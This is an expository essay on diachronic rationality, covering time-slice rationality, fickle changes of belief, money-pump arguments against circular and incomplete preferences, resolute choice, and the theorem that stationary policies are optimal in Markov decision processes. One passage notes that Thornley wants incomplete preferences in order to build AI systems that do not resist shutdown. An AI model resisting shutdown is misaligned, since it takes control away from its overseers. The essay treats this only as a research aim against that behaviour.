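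In *Diachronic Structural Rationality*, Ferrero (2014) accepts one norm that spans time, which prohibits arbitrarily discarding the attitudes one has retained. A mathematician who threw out yesterday's results every morning, without suspecting a faulty memory or a careless proof, could never build on anything. The norm is weaker for intentions than for beliefs. Beliefs are meant to give a picture of the world that anyone could share, so the mathematician can use yesterday's results, or even a colleague's, as they stand, but an intention has to fit what the agent cares about now. For intentions, then, the norm at most rules out arbitrarily dropping them almost as soon as one forms them. Any further case for stable plans depends on their benefits, which Ferrero thinks almost everyone has reason to want.

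### Does the past have any authority?

Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defend *time-slice rationality*. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody 2019) defines this as the thesis that all fundamental requirements of rationality concern a single time. In Hedden's version, what the graduate knows about her own attitudes in March may be useful evidence, just like what she knows about anyone else's, but she has no more duty to defer to her earlier self than to her sister.

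The main argument for the view is that rationality should guide people from their present perspective. Advice to follow through on yesterday's plans is useless to someone who has forgotten them. People can use advice to follow through on the plans they now believe they made yesterday, but that advice concerns only their present beliefs.

Moss also points out that people readily forgive some changes of mind. They object mainly to those that are quick, unreflective, repeated or strategic, and Moss suggests that these may not be genuine changes of mind. Doody replies that opponents can explain the same reactions by saying that someone may break a norm that applies across time and still deserve no blame.

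Doody leaves open whether such norms exist, and asks why they would seem to exist if they don't. In the main example, a game show offers a skiing holiday in box A and a beach holiday in box B. The contestant puts a $50 voucher in one of the boxes and then chooses a box to take home. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher in B. Moments later she finds that she would rather ski, and she takes A without the voucher. Each step made sense when she took it, provided that she had thought the chance of coming to prefer skiing was no more than a half. (In Hedden's original version, she has no settled ranking of the two holidays, which makes her more like the graduate.)

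In another show, a die determines which box holds which holiday, and the one she wants has a five-in-six chance of being in B. She puts the voucher in B, learns that her holiday is in A, and takes A. She has lost the voucher again, but this time she doesn't seem irrational.

Doody's explanation is that only the first contestant could have hidden her loss. Nobody could see her change of heart, so if she had taken B, her preferences would have seemed stable. The second contestant had lost a bet in public and could not hide it. Doody argues that people want to be able to tell a flattering but plausible story about themselves, because others prefer to cooperate with those who are predictable and don't make losing bets. By taking A, the first contestant frustrates a desire that she has *at that moment*. If the desire is strong enough, her choice is irrational judged only by her attitudes at that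 time.

In the two shows, only the second contestant learns anything about the world, and a defender of stability will say that this excuses her. Another pair of Doody's cases avoids this problem because both people learn something. One rents a suit to impress a guest at a party, then finds out that the guest isn't coming. The other rents a raincoat for a camping trip, and it doesn't rain. Both have wasted their money, but wearing the suit anyway would hide the waste, while wearing the raincoat in the sunshine would not. If people feel some pressure to wear the suit and none to wear the raincoat, Doody's account explains the difference and a general norm of stability does not.

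Doody's account also predicts that we will judge Sartre's young man leniently. He has more at stake than his self-image, months pass between his decisions, and he is partly choosing what kind of person to become. Much of this is true of careers too, so the graduate should seem less irrational than the contestant.

### Changing one's mind about the facts

Philosophers have a parallel debate about belief. *Permissivists* hold that two people with exactly the same evidence can rationally believe opposite things. The standard objection, from Roger White, is that a body of evidence cannot support both a claim and its denial. Podgorski, in *Dynamic Permissivism*, accepts this but argues that the basic norms apply to the process of thinking a question over. On this view, when people consider a question, their conclusion must fit the evidence they take into account. But they need not reconsider every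 question whenever new evidence arrives, and they need not always search everything they know.

People with the same evidence can then rationally differ. Suppose two people hold the same belief and both have a subtle clue that counts decisively against it. One has a free weekend, thinks it through, notices the clue and changes their mind. The other plays tennis and keeps the belief. Neither has done anything wrong. The timing of evidence can matter too. Someone who receives a large body of contrary evidence all at once must reconsider, but if the same evidence arrives in tiny monthly pieces over twenty years, no piece may ever be large enough to make reconsidering worthwhile.

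"Nothing new has been learned" can therefore mean either that someone has received no new evidence or that they have also noticed nothing new. The person with the free weekend received no new evidence but did notice something new, which is a good reason to change course. The graduate lacks that reason, because she had already considered everything and found neither career better. Her case has no close parallel in belief. When the evidence for two claims is evenly balanced, Podgorski thinks the only rational response is to believe neither. The graduate can't reject both careers for long, because she has to earn a living.

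In *A Puzzle About Fickleness*, Woodard asks why repeated changes of mind seem worse than a single one. Fran and Tom both study theories of how the aviator Amelia Earhart died. They have the same unchanging evidence and are equally good at assessing it. Tom believes until mid-June that she died in a plane crash, then reassesses the evidence and concludes that she died in Japanese captivity. Fran also reassesses the evidence each time, but she switches between the two theories every day for a month.

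Woodard's explanation is that Fran's own record becomes evidence. Each reversal makes it more likely that she will reverse herself again, and that she is a poor judge of this question. After enough reversals, she should suspend judgement. Tom has reversed himself only once, which proves as little as getting one of two trivia questions wrong. The claim that the evidence supports only one response wouldn't explain why Fran seems worse than Tom. If that response was to suspend judgement all along, both were wrong every day of the month, and Fran would still seem worse.

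On this account, frequent changes can also be rational. Someone working through complicated evidence may notice something new each time, and philosophers often have to change their minds several times to reach a view they can defend. Woodard cites research on multiple-choice tests, which mostly finds that people who reconsider and change an answer are more likely to end up with the right one. The time between changes matters mainly because people are more likely to have learned something or improved their judgement after a longer gap.

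The problem is what Fran now knows about her record, so none of this gives past beliefs any authority. If someone had drugged her into forgetting her record, Woodard would call her merely unfortunate. A defender of time-slice rationality can accept this, but has more trouble with people who change their beliefs without thinking. Woodard imagines Wendy, who jumps at random to the one belief her evidence supports, and Cal, who reasons carefully and gets it wrong. If rationality depends only on whether beliefs fit the evidence at each moment, Wendy is rational and Cal is not, which seems backwards. Hedden answers that there are also secondary norms, such as having a general disposition to follow the evidence, and that Cal's disposition excuses him.

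Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that earlier beliefs sometimes affect what it is rational to believe now, independently of present evidence. Suppose you build a perfect copy of your brain, keep it in a vat, and activate it on Friday. You and the copy now have the same experiences and the same apparent memories, so on common assumptions your present evidence makes it about equally likely that you are the original or the copy. Schwarz thinks you should remain confident that you are the original, because you knew on Monday exactly what would happen and it gave you no reason for doubt then. If you relied only on your present evidence, you would lose your knowledge of where you were born and went to school, and you could have foreseen losing it.

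This is a good argument for keeping some beliefs, but it doesn't apply to the graduate. Doubting that you were the original would take you further from the truth, but her choice of nursing can't, because there was no truth about which career was better.

Woodard's argument carries over in part. If the graduate switches careers every month, that shows she is unlikely to finish a year's training in either. It doesn't show that she misjudges the careers, since she may be right each time that neither is better. By the fifth or sixth switch, she has good reason to doubt that she will carry out her latest plan, and she should take this into account before paying another deposit. Her single switch in April gave her very little reason for such doubt.

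### Breaking one's own policy

Some psychologists propose calling an everyday decision irrational when it is inconsistent with a policy the person has previously established. They use the person's own policies as the standard because an onlooker rarely knows what someone wants from a choice that doesn't involve money, and may call it irrational only because they have mistaken the person's goals. A typical case is a dieter who finds a cake very tempting for a few minutes and eats it, breaking a rule that they would endorse before and after. On this definition most people are irrational some of the time, though this is not always foolish.

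The definition handles temptation well but handles policies that turn out to be poor badly. Suppose someone has a rule never to touch their savings. They have $1,000 in an account that pays 1 per cent a year, and they owe $1,000 on a card that charges 20 per cent, so the rule costs them $190 a year. Then, on impulse, they use the savings to pay off the card. The definition classes this decision as irrational, but not the years they spent keeping the rule. This isn't a contradiction, since the definition allows that irrational decisions can be wise. But "irrational" then means only that someone broke a rule, which gives them no reason to have kept it.

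One could repair the definition with Broome's idea that an intention binds only until the agent repudiates it. The saver who sees what the rule costs and abandons it then hasn't violated a binding intention, even if they could have done the sum at any time. But neither has a dieter who abandons the diet just before eating the cake. To distinguish the two, we have to ask whether the person had a good reason to give up the policy, and the policy itself doesn't determine that.

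## Can an agent whose choices depend on its past be exploited?

Another way to test a change of course is to ask whether it leaves the agent worse off, by its own preferences, than it could have been. If so, something is wrong with the agent's choices or with the preferences behind them. Money-pump arguments rely on this test. The best-known money pump exploits an agent that always chooses the same way when the same options come up again, though one might expect these arguments to work against agents whose choices vary.

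### The standard pump and the reply from foresight

*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because the pay is much better. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post because it carries more prestige for only a little less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each switch, from full to assistant, from assistant to associate, and from associate back to full, so he ends up with his original contract and $60 less. His policy is stationary, since he always makes the same choice from the same pair of contracts, and he loses money because his preferences are cyclic.

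He could have avoided it by thinking ahead. Suppose he knows the dean will make these three offers in this order and will stop as soon as he refuses one. He can use *backward induction*, which means working out his last choice first and using it to predict the results of earlier ones. At the third offer he would pay to go from associate to full professor. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him a full professor who has paid $60, and he would rather be an assistant professor who has paid $20. Since he will refuse the second offer, accepting the first leaves him with a contract he prefers to the one he started with, so he trades once and stops.

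This is a serious reply, because someone who knows more than you do can take advantage of you however rational you are. A good money pump therefore has to work on a victim who knows the whole scheme. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz describes one that he devised in 1997. It has three stages, and if the academic refuses an offer, the dean repeats it at the next stage. At the last stage the academic will accept, because he prefers what he is offered to what he has. At the second stage he knows that he will trade at the last stage whatever he does now, so if he trades now he will end up one step further round the circle, which he always prefers. The same reasoning applies at the first stage, so he makes all three trades and loses his $60.

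That argument assumes that he would still trust himself to choose rationally after choosing irrationally, which is doubtful. Gustafsson's *Upfront Money Pump* doesn't need this assumption. The academic holds the full professorship, and the dean makes him up to three offers, stopping if he accepts one.

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap it for the associate professorship, at no charge.
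3. Swap it for the assistant professorship, at no charge.

If the academic reached the third offer, he would take it. At the second offer he is therefore choosing between associate and assistant, and he would choose associate. At the first, he is choosing between the associate professorship and a full professorship that costs him $20. He prefers the full professorship, so he pays, although he could have kept it for nothing by refusing all three offers. If small differences in money would not change his preferences, he could lose more than a million dollars over a longer series of offers.

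Given his preferences, he is right to pay, since he can't rely on himself to refuse the later offers. Gustafsson blames the circular preferences that put him in this position.

The argument assumes that, at the third offer, the academic compares the assistant professorship with the full one and ignores that he has already refused two offers in order to keep the full one. This reasoning relies on separability, which in Gustafsson's version is the principle that whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Someone who rejects separability can plan to refuse all three offers and then refuse the assistant professorship because that was the plan, so the dean gets nothing. The pump therefore works on an agent whose choices ignore the past, and the proposed cure is to let choices depend on the past.

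### Options that cannot be compared

The cure is easier to accept when it doesn't require the agent to override a preference. Suppose the graduate who cannot compare teaching with nursing has a place on a teaching course with a $1,000 grant (A). The other options are the same course with a $900 grant (A-minus) and a place on a nursing course (B). She prefers A to A-minus, but cannot compare either with B. Someone offers her B in exchange for A, and she accepts, which seems reasonable. Then someone offers her A-minus in exchange for B, and she accepts that too. She is back on the teaching course, but her grant is $100 smaller.

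Her lack of preference isn't indifference. If it were, A and B would have equal utility, and so would B and A-minus. A and A-minus would then have equal utility too, but she prefers A. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same point with pizza toppings and concludes that no utility function can represent such preferences.

An exploiter can't count on her taking the second trade, since she may just as reasonably keep the nursing place. Gustafsson thinks that a rational agent who sees both offers coming would refuse the first. Accepting it could leave her with A-minus, and could not leave her with anything she prefers to A. But an exploiter can use this caution against her. Suppose she starts again with the $1,000 teaching place and receives up to four offers, of which she may accept only one:

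1. the teaching place with $900
2. the teaching place with $800
3. a nursing place with $1,000
4. a nursing place with $900

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. So if she refused the third, she might end up with the $900 nursing place and could not end up with anything better than the $1,000 nursing place on offer. She would therefore accept the third. At the second offer, then, she is choosing between nursing with $1,000 and teaching with $800, and might choose either. So if she refused the first, she might end up teaching with $800 and could not end up with anything she prefers to teaching with $900. She therefore accepts the first offer and gives up $100 for nothing. Gustafsson uses this case to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

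In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) blocks this exploitation with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, the graduate won't take A-minus after giving up A for B. In the longer series, she won't take the $800 teaching place after refusing the $900 one, or the $900 nursing place after refusing the $1,000 one. She can therefore safely refuse the first offer.

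The policy makes her choice between B and A-minus depend on the past. Someone who never had the chance of A may choose either, but the graduate, who gave up A, must choose B, even if they have the same tastes, beliefs and remaining options. She needs to remember only the best of what she has turned down.

Thornley also proves that the policy never requires her to act against a preference. The proof assumes that her preferences are transitive, that she knows the coming offers, and that she uses backward induction. Such an agent goes on to a later choice only if it includes at least one outcome that is no worse than anything she is giving up. Suppose the policy then forbade an outcome X, because it was worse than something she had turned down, and left her only with Y, which she liked less than X. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than what she had turned down, so she would not have gone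 on to a choice between X and Y.

Without foresight, the policy can leave her with no permitted option. If she takes the nursing place and the nursing school unexpectedly closes, she may have to choose between teaching with $900 and teaching with $800, and the policy forbids both. Thornley would say that her bad luck comes from ignorance and reveals no defect in her preferences. That is a fair answer to the money-pump argument, but someone who can't foresee everything needs a policy that still permits an option when she is surprised.

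The policy also allows her to miss sure gains. Suppose she could trade teaching for nursing, and then nursing for teaching with a $1,100 grant. If she refuses the first trade, as the policy permits, she keeps $1,000 when she could have had $1,100. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a stronger rule that prevents this. At each point, the agent considers the plans still open to it that its preferences allow, and follows one that no other such plan would have beaten from an earlier point of view. Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences who follows this rule neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains. The proof does not require transitivity, only that no cycle of preferences and indifferences contains a strict preference. The result also holds under uncertainty if the agent uses a suitable form of backward induction.

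One worry is that such a rule gradually gives the agent complete preferences, because once the graduate has turned down A, she behaves as if she preferred B to A-minus. This matters to Thornley, who wants to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Petersen responds with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but it could have set off towards either. For agents that don't know what choices lie ahead, Petersen proves that the rule fills no gaps in their preferences if no new options appear. If new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how many gaps the rule can fill.

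### The case for resolute choice

Thornley's policy is a modest form of *resolute choice*, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in 1990. As Rabinowicz explains it, a resolute agent considers every outcome it could reach, picks one worth choosing from the whole set, and follows the path to it. Adopting the plan changes how the agent values its later options. For example, the academic might decide to keep the full professorship and then no longer want the assistant post when the dean offers it. This works only if some contract is worth choosing when all of them are available, because if the circle leaves him unable to pick one, he has no plan to follow.

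The economist Mark Machina attacked separability more directly in 1989. In one of his examples, a mother has a single treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. The daughter wins the toss. The mother should now give her the treat, because the son has had his chance. But if only the remaining options mattered, the mother would face the same choice as before and should toss again, so she would never hand over the treat. A defender of separability can reply that "the daughter gets it after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the daughter gets it", though this puts part of the past into the description of the outcome.

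Rabinowicz accepts that resoluteness is possible and useful, but denies that rationality requires it. Resoluteness depends on self-control, which people have in different degrees. Someone who knows that they won't stick to a plan is right to take that into account, and each of their decisions may be rational even if together they lead to a loss. He compares such a person to a couple with shared possessions. Suppose the wife would rather have y than x, and x than z, while her husband would rather have z than y. A trader can give the wife y for x, then the husband z for y, then the wife x for z, and charge a fee each time. The couple would do better to coordinate, but neither of them has circular preferences or is irrational.

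For Rabinowicz, then, vulnerability to exploitation over time does not prove irrationality. He gives another example, this time about belief. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-five chance that brainwashing will lower her confidence in some claim to a half, when it should be three quarters. A bookmaker sells her two tickets. One costs $1 and pays $5 if her confidence falls. The other costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, with a refund if her confidence doesn't fall. Both prices are fair given her current beliefs. If her confidence doesn't fall, she gets the refund and loses the $1 she paid for the first ticket. If it does fall, the bookmaker buys back the second ticket for $10, which will then seem fair to her, so she loses $5 on that ticket and gains $4 on the first. She loses $1 either way, even though it is sensible to expect brainwashing to distort one's judgement.

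The example shows that an exploitable attitude can be well founded, but not that the academic's preferences are. Rabinowicz concedes that the two cases differ in an important way, because the academic doesn't expect his preferences to get worse. He loses money even though they stay the same.

### Is separability argued for or assumed?

Gustafsson assumes separability until near the end of the book, where he defends it by arguing against the alternatives. He distinguishes six ways of being resolute.

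| Approach | What happens once the agent adopts a plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan even when it prefers not to | Choosing against one's overall preference is irrational |
| Revision | It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If the agent must change its preferences to escape, the original ones were at fault |
| Constraint | It becomes unable to deviate | People can break their plans, and binding oneself is an extra option that the original problem lacks |
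| Second-order | It has a further preference for being steadfast, which wins | Its ordinary preferences should already cover everything it cares about |
| Fine-grained | It treats keeping the plan as part of the outcome | Caring about a past plan for its own sake is irrational |
| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers not to | Deviating is not irrational once the reason for the plan has gone |

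The objections to revision and constraint don't assume separability. If adopting a plan alters the academic's preferences or removes his later options, an exploiter can charge him for adopting it, and the price may be too high for him. Rabinowicz replies that a resolute agent does not have to change the problem, because it faces a new choice at every step and can always deviate. But this reply still needs an explanation of why the academic refuses a contract he prefers.

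Gustafsson's case against the academic is strong here. The academic's only reason to refuse the assistant professorship at the third offer is his plan. Even when he made the plan, he preferred the assistant professorship to the full professorship in a choice between the two. To escape the money pump, he must either choose what he likes less or care about having kept a plan, and neither makes his circular preferences seem more reasonable.

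The graduate's case differs because Thornley's policy never requires her to take what she likes less. Gustafsson argues that she has no reason to honour her plan at the last step, since she avoided the plan that ended in the $900 nursing place only because the $1,000 nursing place was better, and the $1,000 one is no longer available. This shows at most that she is allowed to deviate. It doesn't show that she has to deviate, or that she can't know she will keep to her policy.

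Gustafsson anticipates this objection. He holds that it is irrational for her to give up A for B when an offer of A-minus will follow, even if she is certain that she will refuse A-minus. He argues that if she accepted both trades, at least one would have to be a mistake. Separability implies that the second would not be a mistake, so the first would have to be, and whether the first is a mistake can't depend on what she does next. The argument is valid, but it depends crucially on separability. A graduate who knows that she will keep the nursing place risks nothing by accepting it, so it is more plausible to reject separability here than to call her irrational. Gustafsson therefore argues for separability where an agent has a clear preference to follow, and in effect assumes it where the agent has none.

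Completeness is one of the axioms behind expected utility theory, which holds that a rational agent ranks gambles by the average utility of their outcomes. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other standard axioms also use completeness. Gustafsson's argument against circular preferences does not, so it is unaffected if Thornley is right about the graduate.

### Ambiguity and the cost of planning

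Separability also causes trouble for people who dislike bets with unknown odds. In an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse.

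*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 1998) shows how such a person can lose. The example, put into dollars, begins with a choice between two games. In the first, the player tosses a fair coin before drawing a ball. After heads, the player chooses between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red and a bet that pays $100 if it is black, plus a sure $2. After tails, the choice is between the same bet on red and a bet that pays $100 if the ball is yellow, plus a sure $2. The second game offers no further choices and pays a sure $1, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.

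The chance of winning $100 in the second game is one in three, however many balls are black, because the coin gives black and yellow equal weight. In the first game, a player who strongly dislikes unknown odds will bet on red whichever way the coin lands, which also gives a one-in-three chance of $100. The player foresees this and chooses the second game for the extra $1. But playing the first game and betting on black after heads and yellow after tails would have won the $100 in the same cases and paid an extra $2, so the player gives up $1 for certain.

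A resolute player chooses the first game and bets on black after heads, even though by then they would prefer red. Jaffray then changes the game so that after tails the player can bet on black but not yellow. The coin no longer balances the odds, and the best plan is now probably to bet on red after either heads or tails. So whether the player should bet on red or black after heads depends on what they would have been offered after tails. Like Machina, Jaffray concludes that people with such preferences can avoid dominated plans (plans that do worse than another available plan whatever happens), but only by giving up separability.

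This makes good plans hard to compute. Backward induction is efficient because it solves each branch once and then forgets the rest, which works only if the branches are separable. Otherwise the agent has to compare whole plans, and even a moderately large problem has too many of them. Jaffray treats the agent at different times as a series of selves that cooperate, and proposes a shortcut:

1. Assign positive weights to the possible events, as if they were probabilities, and use ordinary backward induction to find the plan with the highest weighted gain. No other plan dominates it. Repeat this with several sets of weights.
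2. Discard every move that belongs to none of the resulting plans.
3. Work backwards through what remains. At each step, let the current self choose by its real preferences, but only among continuations that belong to one of the plans from the first step.

The restriction in the third step is necessary. If each self merely avoids the discarded moves, the agent is safe from money pumps and will never pay to avoid information. But it can still end up with a dominated plan, because moves taken from several good plans may form a bad one when combined. The full procedure always gives an undominated plan, but it may require a later self to accept something it likes much less. Jaffray therefore considers selves that will sacrifice only a limited amount, and for them the procedure sometimes finds no plan.

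Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, draw the opposite lesson from such losses. They argue that sensitivity to ambiguity is irrational, assuming very little about how the agent represents its uncertainty. Suppose someone prefers betting on heads to betting that there is extraterrestrial life, and also prefers betting against heads to betting against extraterrestrial life. Now suppose they will learn whether the two claims match (both true or both false).

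If the claims match, a bet on heads pays the same as a bet on extraterrestrial life, and the two bets against also pay the same, so the person will be indifferent within each pair. If the claims don't match, a bet on heads pays the same as a bet *against* extraterrestrial life, and a bet against heads pays the same as a bet on it. If the person then no longer prefers betting on heads to betting on life, their original preference for betting on heads over betting on life disappears whatever they learn. If they still prefer betting on heads, they must also prefer betting against life to betting against heads, because a bet against life now pays the same as a bet on heads, and a bet against heads the same as a bet on life. In that case, their original preference for betting against heads over betting against life disappears whatever they learn.

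An exploiter can use either result. Suppose the person holds the bet they now prefer, but knows that once they have the information, they will accept a tiny reward to swap that bet for the other one. To prevent this, they will pay a small fee now to avoid both the information and the offer to swap. They could have kept their bet without paying anything if they had refused every offer.

The proof improves on earlier ones because it covers almost any theory of ambiguity on which preferences are complete. It doesn't refute Jaffray, however, since a resolute agent would refuse to swap. The proof also assumes that once people learn something, they compare bets only by what the bets pay in the cases that remain possible. Elga and Gustafsson find this assumption undemanding, and it is undemanding for lottery tickets. But Machina's mother violates it when she gives her daughter the treat because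 the coin might have favoured her son, so anyone who thinks she is right has a reason to reject it.

### When tastes depend on the past

An agent whose tastes depend on its past doesn't have to be resolute. In Haskell's models, someone who tires of a food can still be time consistent, but may need to know the whole history to choose well.

To reduce what such a person must remember, Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, if the person is indifferent between them under every possible future plan, and if this remains true whenever the same next step is added to both. For example, if a diner's tastes depend only on last night's dinner, all histories that end in beef and lead to the same menu become a single state. Haskell proves that this gives the smallest memory that allows the person's preferences to be evaluated step by step. If the available options also depend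 only on this reduced state, then under some technical conditions backward induction on it yields a policy that is optimal among all history-dependent policies. The theorem requires complete preferences and a finite horizon, so it doesn't cover the graduate.

### A toy coherence theorem

A *coherence theorem* links the consistency of an agent's choices to whether the agent can be described as maximising something. Thornley objects that the coherence theorems usually cited don't show that an agent must maximise expected utility or else suffer losses. A toy coherence theorem without exploiters or trades makes the link precise for policies. It assumes that the agent always knows the current state, that each action leads to a known next state, and that only the final state has value. The policy may depend on the date and the current state.

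Suppose that at some date the policy moves to state X from one place and to state Y from another, although both states were available from both places. If the policy is optimal, X and Y must be equally good at that date, and so must the final states to which they lead. Several such conflicts can link many final states together. The theorem is that if conflicts link all the final states, the policy can be optimal only in the trivial case where those states have the same value, and otherwise it can be optimal for some values that are not all equal.

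Acting the same way whenever a situation recurs does not protect an agent from exploitation. Suppose an agent can move from any state to any other at each step, and its policy is always to stay put. Staying put in every state is optimal only if no state is better than any other, so this stationary policy makes sense only for an agent that doesn't care where it ends up.

This argument depends on the assumption that only the final state has value. If the agent could also receive rewards along the way, we could choose rewards that made any policy optimal. For example, twitching is optimal for a creature that values only twitching. The argument also assumes that there is no uncertainty, since an agent that cannot see the whole state may need to act differently to learn or remember something.

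The theorem concerns whether a policy is optimal, and a policy that isn't optimal can still keep the agent safe from a money pump. If the graduate sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A, and varies in the same way between B and A-minus, her choices can be optimal only if all three outcomes have the same value. But she prefers A to A-minus. Thornley's policy still prevents her from ending up with A-minus after turning down A.

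She can also lose if chance decides which offer she gets. Suppose a coin toss gives her a choice between A and B on heads, and between B and A-minus on tails. Taking B on heads and A-minus on tails gives her equal chances of B and A-minus. Taking A on heads and B on tails gives her equal chances of A and B, which is better if she cares only about the odds of each outcome. Petersen's rule compares whole plans, so it excludes the worse one. Thornley's rule allows the worse plan because, if the coin lands tails, she has never turned down A.

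## When is a fixed rule provably as good as any other?

In a large class of problems, the best stationary policy does as well as any policy that uses the past, so an agent gains nothing by acting differently when a state recurs. Other stationary policies may do much worse, as always staying put usually does. The proof that the best one is good enough is short, and any problem in which the agent does gain by acting differently must violate at least one of its assumptions.

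### The Bellman equation

The problems in this class are Markov decision processes with discounted rewards and finitely many states and actions. As before, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the reward for that step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The agent wants the highest possible expected value of

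*r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>2</sub> + …,

where *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward in round *t* and the *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now. Impatience is one reason to discount. Another is that the process may end, which Grand-Clément describes as the original interpretation from the 1950s. If there is a 10 per cent chance after every round that everything stops, the expected total reward is the same sum with γ = 0.9.

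Suppose a worker earns 1 a round in her home town. She can move permanently to the city, earning nothing in the round she moves and 2 in every later round. The *value* of a state is the most she can expect from that state onwards. With γ = 0.9, the city is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20. At home, moving is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, and staying is worth 1 plus 0.9 times the value of being at home next round. The value of home is the larger of the two, and 18 is the only number that satisfies this condition. Staying is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, which is less than 18, so she should move.

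The general form of this calculation is the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

*v*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*v*(*s*′)].

Each state has its own equation, which sets the state's value to the most that any action offers there, counting the next reward and the discounted value of the state that follows.

### Why the past cannot help

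The theorem is that some stationary policy is optimal among all policies, including history-dependent ones. It is often named after the statistician David Blackwell, whose *Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1965) also covers infinite sets of states. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), Blackwell credited the finite case to a book by Ronald Howard. Grand-Clément's proof has three steps.

1. **The Bellman equation has exactly one solution.** Take two guesses at the values of the states, and suppose they differ by at most *d* in any state. Put each guess into the right-hand side of the equation. The rewards are the same for both, and γ multiplies the guesses, so the total for each action differs by at most γ*d*. The highest totals therefore also differ by at most γ*d*. Every further substitution shrinks the gap by the same factor, so all guesses converge on the same values, *V*, which solve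 the equation. There can't be a second solution, because substitution would leave both solutions unchanged and yet bring them closer together.
2. **A stationary policy earns these values.** In each state, pick an action that attains the maximum, and always take it there. The value of this policy satisfies the Bellman equation with the chosen action in place of the maximum. That equation also has only one solution, by the same argument, and *V* solves it. The policy therefore earns *V*(*s*) from every state *s*.
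3. **No policy earns more.** Suppose an agent has reached state *s* after some history. It may choose its next action by any rule it likes. Whatever it chooses, the expected reward plus γ times the expected *V* of the next state is at most *V*(*s*), because *V*(*s*) is the maximum over all actions. Repeating this for *n* rounds shows that the expected discounted reward from those rounds, plus γ<sup>*n*</sup> times the expected *V* of the state reached, is at most *V* of the starting state. As *n* grows, the last term shrinks to zero, so no policy can expect more than *V* in total.

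In the third step, the past affects only which action the agent chooses, and no action can be worth more than the maximum, whatever happened before.

Grand-Clément reaches the same conclusion by another argument. A policy's expected total reward depends only on the probabilities that the agent will be in each state and take each action there, discounted and summed over all rounds. A stationary policy that, in each state, chooses actions at random in proportion to their sums produces the same sums, so it has the same expected reward. For example, if the worker stays at home for exactly one round and then moves, her sums at home are 1 for staying and 0.9 for moving. The matching stationary policy is to move with probability 0.9/1.9, or about 47 per cent, in every round that she is still at home. Both policies are worth 17.2.

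The two policies match only in expected total reward. She moves on a definite date under the first but might stay for years under the second, so someone who cares about risk, or about the pattern of rewards over time, may prefer one to the other.

### What the theorem assumes and what it permits

The full list of assumptions is as follows.

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, and these probabilities never change.
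- The agent knows these probabilities.
- The agent always knows which state it is in.
- The agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards, with a constant discount factor below 1.
- There is no last round.

The assumption that the probabilities never change also excludes other agents who adjust their behaviour in response to the policy. An optimal stationary policy still exists without the assumption that the agent knows the probabilities, but the agent then can't work out which policy it is and may have to vary its actions to find out.

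Even when every assumption holds, an agent that varies its behaviour need not be making a mistake. The theorem shows that some stationary policy is optimal, so varying can't do better than the best fixed rule, but Grand-Clément warns against concluding that every optimal policy is stationary. If γ were 0.5, the city would be worth 4 and home 2, and staying and moving would both be worth 2. The worker could then stay for three rounds and leave in the fourth, or decide by the weather, without losing anything. Similarly, a diner who finds beef and lamb exactly equal can alternate between them.

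An optimal policy may also include bad actions in states it never reaches. If the worker starts in the city, her policy for her home town makes no difference to her total. Grand-Clément therefore distinguishes optimal policies from *uniformly* optimal ones, which are best from every starting state. The stationary policy in the proof is uniformly optimal.

### Objectives that need no memory

Memory is also useless for some objectives other than discounted reward. In 2005, Hugo Gimbert and Wiesław Zielonka worked out exactly which objectives have this property in a family of two-player games. *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* (Bouyer, Le Roux and colleagues, 2020) explains and extends their result.

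In these games, two players move a pebble around a finite graph forever. Each point belongs to one player, who chooses the edge by which the pebble leaves. Nothing happens by chance, and both players see everything. Every edge has a label, such as a payment, so each play produces an endless sequence of labels. The two players rank these sequences in opposite orders. A player needs no memory if some optimal strategy always takes the same edge from the same point.

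Gimbert and Zielonka proved that both players can play optimally without memory in every such game if and only if the ranking and its opposite are monotone and selective.

A ranking is *monotone* if adding the same beginning to two sequences never reverses a strict preference between them. A hotel guest who wants exactly one dessert during an endless stay has a ranking that isn't monotone. The guest ranks "one dessert, then none" above "no dessert ever", but adding an evening with a dessert to the beginning of both reverses the order, because the first then contains two desserts. So when the waiter offers a dessert, the guest has to remember whether they have already had one.

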